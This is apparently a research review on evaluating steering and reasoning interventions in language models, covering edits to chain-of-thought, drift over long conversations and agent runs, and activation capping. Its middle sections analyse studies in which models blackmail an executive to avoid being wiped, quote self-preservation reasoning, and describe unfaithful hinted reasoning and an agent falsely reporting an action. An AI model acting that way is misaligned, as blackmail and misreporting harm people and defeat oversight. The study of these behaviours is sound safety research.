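Steering could also start midway through an answer. The model would write the first half of each answer without the vector, then continue from that point both with and without it. The test would include answers that were going well, and would group the continuations by whether the unsteered model usually succeeds from the same point. This would show whether steering rescues failing answers but harms good ones. Alternatively, steering could cover only the first few tokens, which preserved general ability better than full steering in experiments by Zhu and Zhu.

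Starting midway changes the cache as well as the text. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they applied the vector to the supplied prefix in the recovery test. If they did not, attention to thousands of unsteered positions would have diluted the cache effect. Running the midway test once with a steered cache for the first half and once with an unsteered one would measure the difference.

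## Inserted and resampled sentences in written reasoning

Researchers can also intervene on a reasoning model through its tokens alone, by editing the text it writes before its answer (its chain of thought). The usual experiment keeps the reasoning up to some point, inserts or replaces a sentence, and lets the model continue from that fixed prefix. Sentences written by a researcher can understate an effect here, because they often change the outcome little, while sentences on the same theme that the model wrote itself can change it a lot.

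### Early tests with inserted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses its written reasoning or would give the same answer anyway. They took reasoning by a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks and had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake. The first model then continued from the mistake and answered. The answer changed in roughly half of the cases on algebra word problems but only about 7% on easy science questions, averaged over the position of the mistake.

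If inserting a mistake into a model's written reasoning changes its answer, this suggests that the model was using the reasoning. It is harder to interpret an unchanged answer, because the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake. The inserted sentence may also have fit its context so badly that it had little effect on the text that followed.

In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with letting the model finish, using 20 reasoning traces by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on hard mathematics problems. Calculations had the largest effect when they forced an answer after each sentence, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let the model write the rest of its reasoning 100 times.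 A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, whose effect shows only if the model can carry it out.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues had published at Anthropic earlier that year. The model plays a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. For every sentence in these traces, they had the model write 100 new continuations, starting just before that sentence.

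They then tried to deter the model by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise invited it to reconsider. Some off-policy sentences were handwritten, some came from other models' reasoning, and some came from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

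The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing blackmail by up to 100% for some targets. The results were similar in a second scenario about whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues had chosen the five positions in each trace where the original sentence mattered most, but random positions gave the same pattern.

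The model's immediate reactions to the insertions differed far less. Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it but carried on, or shifted its plan. The table gives the share of insertions followed by a plan shift, including in a further test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
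|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled sentences differed by less than three percentage points on this measure, although their effects on the final decision were very different. One reason may be that a plan shift can go in any direction. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and began to consider using his affair against him. This counts as a plan shift, but towards the behaviour the sentence was meant to prevent. The model may also return to its first plan a few sentences later. The measure covers only the next 128 characters, so it cannot detect either problem.

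### Does the wording explain the difference?

Without steering, the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations depend only on the tokens so far, regardless of who wrote them. If a researcher wrote exactly the sentence that the model would have sampled, every possible continuation would have the same probability. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from their words and how these relate to the text before them.

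Macar and colleagues' examples suggest that off-policy and resampled sentences differ in content as well as in probability. The off-policy sentences are mostly generic, such as "But I'm not sure", while the resampled ones often respond to the previous thought. For example, after the model considered getting Kyle's passcode through the woman he was seeing, it wrote "However, that's speculative" and moved on to emailing the board about business risks. A handwritten objection to this particular idea might have worked just as well.

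Two further results fit this explanation. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so high probability alone is not enough to match the effect of resampling. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones. The researchers suggest that corrections there depend less on context. For example, "Let me check that again" makes sense after almost any calculation.

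The choice of positions may also favour resampling. A researcher can insert a handwritten sentence anywhere, but can use a resampled one only where the model sometimes writes a sentence with that meaning. The outcome may still be undecided at these positions. The rate of blackmail at any point is the average over the sentences the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. If the rate is 60%, and a doubtful sentence that the model writes 10% of the time lowers it to zero, the other sentences must lead to blackmail about 67% of the time on average. A sentence can have an effect this large only where the outcome is still undecided.

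*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of another possibility, that models notice foreign text and disregard it. Even when a prompt warned four large open reasoning models that their reasoning might have been edited, they were usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether it had been. They did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. When they knew there had been an edit, they could often locate an irrelevant inserted step, but almost never a paraphrased or deleted one.

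A model may still react to text that it does not identify as foreign. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word during generation. In 19 models, this derailed 62–97% of replies, but fewer than 0.1% of replies overall mentioned the substitution. Off-policy text can therefore have large effects, at least when the disturbance is repeated.

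In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models text that argued against the models' usual preferences. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to say the text was not their own, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them more likely to return to their usual answer. If this also holds for the blackmail scenario, an unfamiliar style alone would not explain why the models kept to their plans after a handwritten sentence was inserted.

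A direct test would vary content and probability separately. Researchers could reword a resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" to make the same objection in words the model would rarely use. They could then compare its effect with that of the original and of generic high-probability sentences inserted at the same positions. If the reworded sentence worked as well as the original, relevance would matter more than being on-policy. Without such a test, the results support resampling as a better method but don't show exactly why it works.

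### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence often fails to remove its idea, because the model writes something similar later. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience. They resample from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, repeating until the idea no longer returns. The resilience score is the number of times the idea came back.

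This affects how to measure a sentence's importance. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence and $T_i, T_{i+1}, \dots$ the sentences of a new continuation. Write $T \not\approx S$ if two sentences differ in meaning, which the researchers judge by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. Bogdan and colleagues had defined importance as the KL divergence between the outcomes $A$ with a different sentence at position $i$ and the outcomes with the original one:

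$$I(S_i) = D\big(p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\big)$$

Macar and colleagues' stricter measure uses only continuations in which the idea stays absent to the end:

$$I^{++}(S_i) = D\big(p(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model commits blackmail in 80% of continuations after it writes "I could email Kyle about the affair". Researchers then collect 100 continuations that start with a different sentence. In 75 of them the idea returns later, and 60 of these end in blackmail. In the other 25 it never returns, and 5 end in blackmail. The overall rate is 65%, not far below 80%, so the first measure is only

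$$0.65\,\log\frac{0.65}{0.80} + 0.35\,\log\frac{0.35}{0.20} \approx 0.06 \text{ nats}$$

Among the 25 continuations without the idea, the rate is 20%, and the stricter measure is

$$0.20\,\log\frac{0.20}{0.80} + 0.80\,\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

The first measure makes the sentence look almost irrelevant because the model usually finds its way back to the same idea.

The stricter measure selects continuations by what the model writes after the edit, so it no longer compares the results of a single controlled change. A trace that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. This may partly explain the high scores of planning sentences in the blackmail scenario.

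### Sentences about survival

The scenario seems to show a model acting to protect itself, and the traces contain sentences like "My primary goal is survival." In all four models, these self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category, with scores of about 1 to 4. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, this means that removing such a sentence changed the frequency of any type of response by at most about 4 percentage points on average. Inserting self-preservation sentences, whether handwritten or resampled, also had almost no effect.

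The selection problem, if anything, makes this result more convincing. If traces without talk of survival also tended to avoid blackmail for other reasons, that would inflate the score, but the score is still close to zero. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival probably justify a decision more than they cause it. Recognising that the affair gave the model leverage, and planning to use it, appeared to matter more.

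Self-preservation could still play a part in the decision despite this result. The prompt describes the coming wipe and includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. Both remain in the prompt when a sentence is deleted from the reasoning. The model could also represent a goal internally without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive.

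### Hints that add up over a trace

A small influence on each sentence can have a large effect on the answer. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

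They then transplanted the first sentence of this trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on, each time letting the model finish 100 times. Like the earlier replay of steered text with an unsteered cache, this isolates the influence that passes through the written tokens. The model gave the suggested answer more often as the transplanted text got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

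Such small effects can add up. Suppose the suggested answer starts with a probability of 5% and each sentence multiplies the answer's odds by 1.1. One sentence raises the probability to about 5.5%, a change far too small to detect with 100 continuations, but 40 sentences raise it to about 70%. The effect of a steering vector could build up in the same way.

Some of the measured increase would have occurred without a hint, however, because the researchers chose traces that end in the suggested answer, and that answer becomes more likely as any such trace nears its end. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is specific to hinted reasoning. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, which is better evidence of a bias. The model seems to have questioned its reasoning less when the reasoning was heading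 towards the suggested answer.

A similar pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The researchers gave it the same résumés under names typical of Black women or White men. In nearly all cases, any one kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview by a few percentage points at most. On one résumé, for example, a remark that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Differences in which sentences the model wrote statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision on average, although the model almost never gave ethnicity or gender as a reason.

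### How robust is reasoning to edits?

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata published a much larger test of edited reasoning in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026). They tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, only on problems that all nine had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut off each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits. The edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters, and a paraphrase of everything so far. The model then wrote eight continuations, and they counted it as robust on that problem if at least five were correct.

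Most models were robust in nearly all cases, though edits near the start did more harm and the smallest model was clearly the least robust. In a harder test on logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.1%, and the smallest model's from 63.4% to 45.6%.

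These results agree with the small effects of off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario, but suggest a different reason for them. The models often pointed out the problem in their written reasoning. After an inserted passage about slavery, one wrote that the task was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. A small effect may therefore accurately measure a model's ability to recover on tasks where it can find the correct answer. A model can't check by calculation whether to blackmail someone, so recovery in mathematics is weak evidence about how stable such decisions are.

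The insertions also made the reasoning longer, which the correct final answers do not show. Wikipedia text added 53–167% to its length in seven of the nine models and more than 600% in the other two. A wrong step added 9–32% in eight models. In the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the reasoning became about five times as long after either a wrong or a correct step, so the mistake was probably not the cause.

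The most harmful edit overall was the paraphrase, which was supposed to preserve meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the model then continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 8%, and in most models the reasoning also became much shorter. This is evidence that wording can matter apart from content, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the paraphrase rewrote the whole prefix, while the other edits changed only one step. A judge model also found that 7% of a sample of paraphrased mathematics traces were not fully equivalent to the originals.

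Adding a single word can have a substantial effect. On the logic problems, one edit replaced a step with the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. When this edit was made 10% of the way through, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over models. The average without "Wait" was therefore below 80%, so recovery was far from complete. After most other edits, adding "Wait" raised the share by less than 3 points.

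The study is also better evidence about how models recover from another model's mistakes than from their own, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the wrong steps and false facts. Models have a blind spot for their own errors, so a model may find it harder to notice a mistake it would naturally make. Researchers could test this by resampling the model's reasoning until it makes a mistake on its own, then measuring how often it recovers.

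Models also recover much less well when foreign text replaces all of their reasoning so far. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* began DeepSeek models' reasoning with unhelpful text, such as a complete line of thought about a different question, and accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original value. In 28 of 30 inspected failures after short irrelevant openings, the largest model continued with the irrelevant topic. It questioned itself at least once in 29 of the 30, but only about details of the wrong problem. The models in the February study had usually written at least a tenth of a correct solution before the edit, which gave them something to return to.

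## Drift in long conversations and agent runs

"Drift" can mean three things in a long conversation or agent run. The unsteered model's behaviour may change over the turns. A steering vector may have a larger or smaller effect at turn 50 than at turn 1. Steering may gradually damage something it should not affect, such as the accuracy of an agent's tool calls. Let $b_t(\alpha)$ be how often a target behaviour occurs at turn $t$ under steering strength $\alpha$, and let $c_t(\alpha)$ be the same frequency for a behaviour that steering should not affect.

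| Kind of drift | What to follow over the turns |
|---|---|
| Behavioural drift | $b_t(0)$ |
| Change in the steering effect | $b_t(\alpha) - b_t(0)$ |
| Build-up of side effects | $c_t(\alpha) - c_t(0)$ |

In a hypothetical example, the rate of harmful replies rises from 10% at the first turn to 40% at the twentieth without steering, and from 5% to 35% with it. The vector still lowers the rate by 5 percentage points at the twentieth turn, as it did at the first, but someone who saw only the steered results might conclude that it had stopped working. To separate the three kinds of drift, researchers need results for each turn, both with and without steering.

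### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer in the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far it has moved from that character. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the residual stream over the response tokens, using only answers in which a judge model detected the role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as its ordinary self, minus the average over all fully adopted roles. It points largely the same way as the direction along which the roles differ most (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer).

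To see which conversations move a model along the axis, the researchers had three other models play the user in 100 conversations per subject area, each up to 15 turns long. All three target models stayed close to their default position when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the latest user message predicted the position of the model's next reply quite well ($R^2$ of 0.53–0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10). Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. The behavioural drift they observed therefore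 looks more like a response to the user's changing messages than a buildup of errors inside the model. But the user also responds to the model, so the two can still push each other further from where they began.

A model far from its default assistant persona is more likely to give harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't determine whether it will. In an experiment that gave a model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, the model's position after the first turn correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

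### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models near their default with activation capping. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as a threshold, they change the activation $h$ to

$$h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Capping raises the activation's component along the axis to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector no matter how far the model has moved. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the assistant's average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 at every token.

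The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona and then asked it a harmful question. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, similar prompts had produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26–35%. They also used these test results to choose the layers and the threshold, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works.

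Each of these full rollouts ends after one reply, so they show that capping works at the first turn but not whether its effect lasts.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The evidence on longer conversations comes from case studies. In one, a user became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen gave more measured answers and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

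In the capped versions, the researchers replayed the user messages from the original conversations while the model generated its replies freely, so the test lies somewhere between teacher forcing and a full rollout. A real user who received a cautious answer at the third turn might have calmed down, argued harder or left. The latest user message strongly predicted the model's position, so the replay held constant one of the main influences on drift.

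The case studies therefore show that a capped model can reply better to a given series of escalating messages. They don't test whether capping stops the conversation from escalating, or whether users find ways around it. Using scripted messages could make the test harder, because they keep escalating where a real user might have stopped, or easier, because they include no arguments against the capped model's new answers. Lu and colleagues report that the mismatch between the scripted messages and the new answers did not greatly disrupt the conversations, but a conversation can flow well even if no real user would have had it.

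In one case study, the conversation began by telling Qwen to act as an insider-trading broker, and capping removed the model's initial movement away from the assistant. The researchers describe reading the model's position at the middle layer, but they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64. Capping those layers can affect a lower layer only through the generated tokens. If the researchers also read the capped run at the middle layer, the steadier position must have come from the different words the capped model wrote.

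The simulated users from the earlier experiment could fill most of this gap by talking live to capped and uncapped models on the same subjects. The researchers could then compare harmful replies, needless refusals and repetition at each turn.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing with every turn. They give the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation so far, and let $D_t$ be the KL divergence of the tested model's predictions from the reference's at turn $t$. They describe its course by

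$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder of the goal. The divergence settles around a level $D^*$ if $g_t$ is negative above that level and positive below it. For example, if $D^*$ is 10 and each turn halves the distance to it, a divergence of 18 falls on average to 14, then 12, then 11.

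In one experiment, researchers asked models to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while also giving them instructions that favored a more personal and conversational style. In the other, models played customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks. In both experiments, the divergence fluctuated but did not rise steadily. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 in τ-bench lowered the average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge model's rating of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

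Dongre and colleagues tested for a pull towards equilibrium by fitting the line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. They interpret a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium as $-a/b$.

| Model | Condition | Slope $b$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 |
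| Llama 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergences were independent random draws around a constant average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The expected slope would be about −1, and the line would explain about half of the variation. The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders each explain 49%, so the data are compatible with no carry-over from one turn to the next. That would still be evidence against runaway growth, but there would be no accumulated drift for a restoring force to reverse.

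The steepest slope, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, is inconsistent with a stable equilibrium. In the fitted model, each turn multiplies the distance from $D^*$ by $1+b$. Here that factor is −1.44, so the divergence would swing from one side of the equilibrium to the other by growing amounts. An eight-turn run provides only seven changes to fit, which may explain this estimate. Reminders also raised the larger Llama's estimated equilibrium, although they lowered its average divergence in τ-bench.

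A stable level can also be harmful. When the tested model's own conversation supplies the prefixes, the divergences of successive turns add up by the chain rule, so two models can become steadily easier to tell apart while $D_t$ stays flat. A model could also settle far from its default position and keep giving bad advice. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. If the current message largely sets a model's position, behaviour should stay roughly level while the user's demands stay similar and shift when those demands change.

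### Attractors in conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations end up when both sides can react. Pairs of unsteered models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a text embedding, a vector that represents its meaning and style, but did not examine the models' activations.

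When copies of the same model debated each other, their replies moved from a shared starting region towards a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call attractor-like. They support this partly with a separation score, which compares the squared distances between two models' final replies with the spread of one model's own. The formula gives a value above 1 for almost any two sets of points, and about 2 for two sets with the same centre and spread. Ko and Geiping note that every model scored above 1, but four of the eight scored below 2. Repeated runs are better evidence because they ended in similar places with different random seeds. Models also separated when they had no assigned side to argue.

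Ko and Geiping cite an earlier report from Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do.

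A steered model might change its partner's messages, which might then strengthen or cancel the steering effect. A replay with fixed user messages removes this mutual influence. The attractor study did not steer any model, so it does not show whether a steering vector can change where a conversation ends up or only how it gets there.

### The feedback path through an environment

An agent acts on an environment, such as a file system, a shop or a simulated house. Without an environment, earlier steering affects later predictions through the generated tokens and the cache. An agent's actions also change the state of the world, $w_t$, which determines what the agent observes later:

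$$w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(w_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $T$ and $O$ are the environment's rules, which may be random. The transcript usually shows only part of the world's state, and editing the transcript does not undo an action, as in the earlier experiment with a wrongly stored value.

The environment can expose a mistake that the model would have missed, but the model may not use that feedback. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to put two CDs in a safe. It tried to pick up the second CD while still holding the first, and the environment rejected the action. The agent still wrote that it had taken the CD, walked to the safe and repeatedly tried to put in a CD it wasn't holding. Without an environment to reject its actions, the model might have continued from the false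 sentence to a coherent story about two CDs in a safe.

The chain rule for KL divergence also holds for agents. Given the same history and action, the environment responds with the same probabilities whether or not the agent is steered, so its terms cancel and only the agent's own tokens contribute to the divergence. Researchers can therefore score a steered agent on the unsteered agent's saved runs to bound how much the outcomes can differ, as with plain text. But agent runs are long, so the bound is weak. If an agent takes 50 steps of 100 tokens each, an average KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token still allows the success rate to change by up to 50 percentage points. Changing one token, such as a digit in a product number, can make a run fail.

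### Steering agents in ALFWorld and WebShop

Zhao and colleagues steered three small models through whole runs in four text environments. These include ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks in up to 50 steps, and WebShop, where it has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a description. One baseline used contrastive activation addition (CAA) with a single vector computed from the whole dataset. The researchers' own method retrieves the eight past tasks most similar to the current one and builds a vector from them by contrasting either successful runs with failed ones, or effective steps with repeated and invalid ones. The vector stays the same for the whole run.

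The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and average rewards for WebShop.

| Model and environment | No steering | Fixed CAA vector | Task-specific vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.9 | 23.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 30.6 | 26.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 39.6 | 47.0 | 56.7 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, WebShop | 32.2 | 13.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 44.8 | 25.5 | 48.0 |
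| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 46.3 | 20.7 | 48.2 |

The fixed CAA vector cut WebShop rewards by 43–57%, while the task-specific vectors raised all six scores. Using one vector for every task cannot fully explain the damage, because another fixed vector, computed with Mass-Mean, changed WebShop rewards by less than 6 points. Steering strength may also matter. For the task-specific vectors, the researchers chose the largest strength that kept the KL divergence of the next-token predictions below a threshold.

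Apart from one plotted task, these are final scores, so they can't be used to tell whether the CAA vector did harm from the first step or its side effects built up. The vector did more damage in WebShop, where runs are shorter, which is weak evidence against a build-up that depends only on length. In the plotted ALFWorld task, the unsteered agent took 33 steps and a steered one took 14, but a single task is little evidence of how the effects of steering usually change over a run.

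A linear classifier applied to Qwen3-4B's activations from recorded runs distinguished successful runs from failed ones with 88–99.6% accuracy, depending on the environment, and effective steps from failed ones with over 99% accuracy. Yet task-specific steering raised the model's scores by only 9.7 points in ALFWorld and 3.2 in WebShop, and barely changed them in the other two environments. The classification was probably easy. For whole runs, the researchers used the activation at the last token, when the text often already reveals the outcome. They labelled failed steps by signs such as repeated commands and error messages, which are also visible in the text. The classifier may therefore have relied on directions that identify failures after they happen, and steering along those directions would not necessarily help an agent avoid them.

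### Steering a team of agents for up to 200 turns

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, steered teams of ten or twelve agents with separate roles, such as planner, verifier and memory writer, in episodes of up to 200 turns. Their system, ATLAS, takes the model's activations on short descriptions of the current task, the agent's role and the team's shared state. It combines the main directions of all three into a matrix $K$ and changes each activation to

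$$\tilde{h} = (I + \alpha K)\,h$$

This strengthens the part of the activation that already lies along those directions. The task and role directions stay fixed, while the state directions fade by 5% per turn as the system adds new ones.

The table shows results for a twelve-agent team running on Qwen3-8B. EverMemBench consists of questions about existing long conversations. In AMemGym, the agents' earlier choices affect their later inputs. Drift area measures how long the agents' alignment with the three sets of directions stays below a threshold.

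| System | EverMemBench | AMemGym | Drift area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 41.3% | 45.9% | 0.35 |
| ActAdd steering | 45.4% | 50.1% | 0.27 |
| SEA steering | 46.3% | 50.9% | 0.26 |
| MemoryArena-Agent (no steering) | 49.3% | 55.4% | 0.21 |
| ATLAS | 54.1% | 60.1% | 0.11 |

This comparison is between whole systems. ActAdd, which adds vectors made from contrasting prompts, and SEA, which edits activations with a related spectral method, steered only three of the twelve agents. ATLAS steered all twelve and also has its own memory and monitoring mechanisms. Without steering, ATLAS scored 52.1% on EverMemBench, so steering accounts for 2.0 points of its 4.8-point lead over MemoryArena-Agent.

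Steering in the wrong directions was worse than no steering. Random directions gave 47.8%, and leaving out one or two of the three sets gave between 46.8% and 51.6%. When Pramanik and colleagues stopped updating the state directions after the start, the score was 48.9%. A vector that suits the start of a run may therefore become harmful as the situation changes. But random directions lowered the score about as much, so any poorly chosen direction may have this effect, whether or not it is outdated.

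Although the episodes are long, the turn-by-turn results are limited. A plot shows alignment falling over a long conversation for a baseline and staying higher for ATLAS, but the text gives no values for individual turns. The plot has no matching curve for ATLAS with steering switched off, so it can't show how the steering effect changes over time. ATLAS also strengthens the same directions that define alignment, so some improvement on this measure is built in. Ratings from a separate judge model avoid this problem. The judge rated ATLAS agents as staying within their assigned roles 93.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for SEA, but these figures are averages over turns.

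In a pilot study of 14,832 turns, 87% of failures occurred within two turns of alignment falling below the threshold. A drop in alignment may therefore be a useful warning of behavioural drift. But the researchers tested the removal of steering only on EverMemBench, so steering's separate contribution is unknown in AMemGym, where early mistakes affect later observations.

### Measuring outcomes at every step

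Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how the effect of an intervention depends on when it happens. Their interventions, which they call steering, inserted text messages and did not edit activations. They took 1,864 runs by two agents in AppWorld (a set of simulated apps), ALFWorld and WebShop. For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, added one of four kinds of message, and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The messages included the agent's own reflection on its progress and a next action written by a stronger model.

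In AppWorld, adding a message at a random step lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded. This happened with all four kinds of message, and the drop was as large as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, because a run that already has the full score can't score higher when repeated. The best step at which to intervene also varied with the kind of message. When the steps within a run were ranked by how much each kind helped, the rankings for different kinds correlated at only 0.02–0.19.

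This design would work for steering vectors too. Researchers could replay a run to a chosen step, restore the environment, and continue with and without the vector. Repeating the comparison at successive steps would show whether the steering effect changes over a run. To test whether side effects build up, they could start steering at step 1, 10 or 20 and compare error rates over the same later steps. If agents steered for longer made more errors in those steps, the damage would have accumulated. Controllers that decide when to steer during a run would also need this information.

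## Interventions designed for free generation

Full steering adds the same vector at every generated token, regardless of what the model has written so far. Researchers have tried to limit the damage by steering for a shorter time, choosing which tokens to steer, or adjusting the strength to the current activation. Others train the model on prefixes it has written instead of modifying its activations.

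### Steering a few tokens and stopping

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-of-averages vector at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then lets the model generate without further intervention. The shortest version changes only the last prompt token, so steering ends before the model has written anything.

The researchers compared one-token, five-token and full steering in four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B). In three of the five tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, sound positive or sound polite. In the other two, it had to solve mathematics problems and end with a line giving the answer, either in a box or in plain text. To measure side effects, the researchers tested accuracy on the mathematics problems or on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used 50 separate examples to choose the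 layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less, though full steering had a stronger effect in some settings. In OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens gave more control than steering one but lowered accuracy somewhat. Steering strengths that faded over time or adapted to the model's state also sometimes gave more control, but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave better control over refusals and plain-text answers. An instruction to answer in plain text has to override models' tendency to box mathematical answers.

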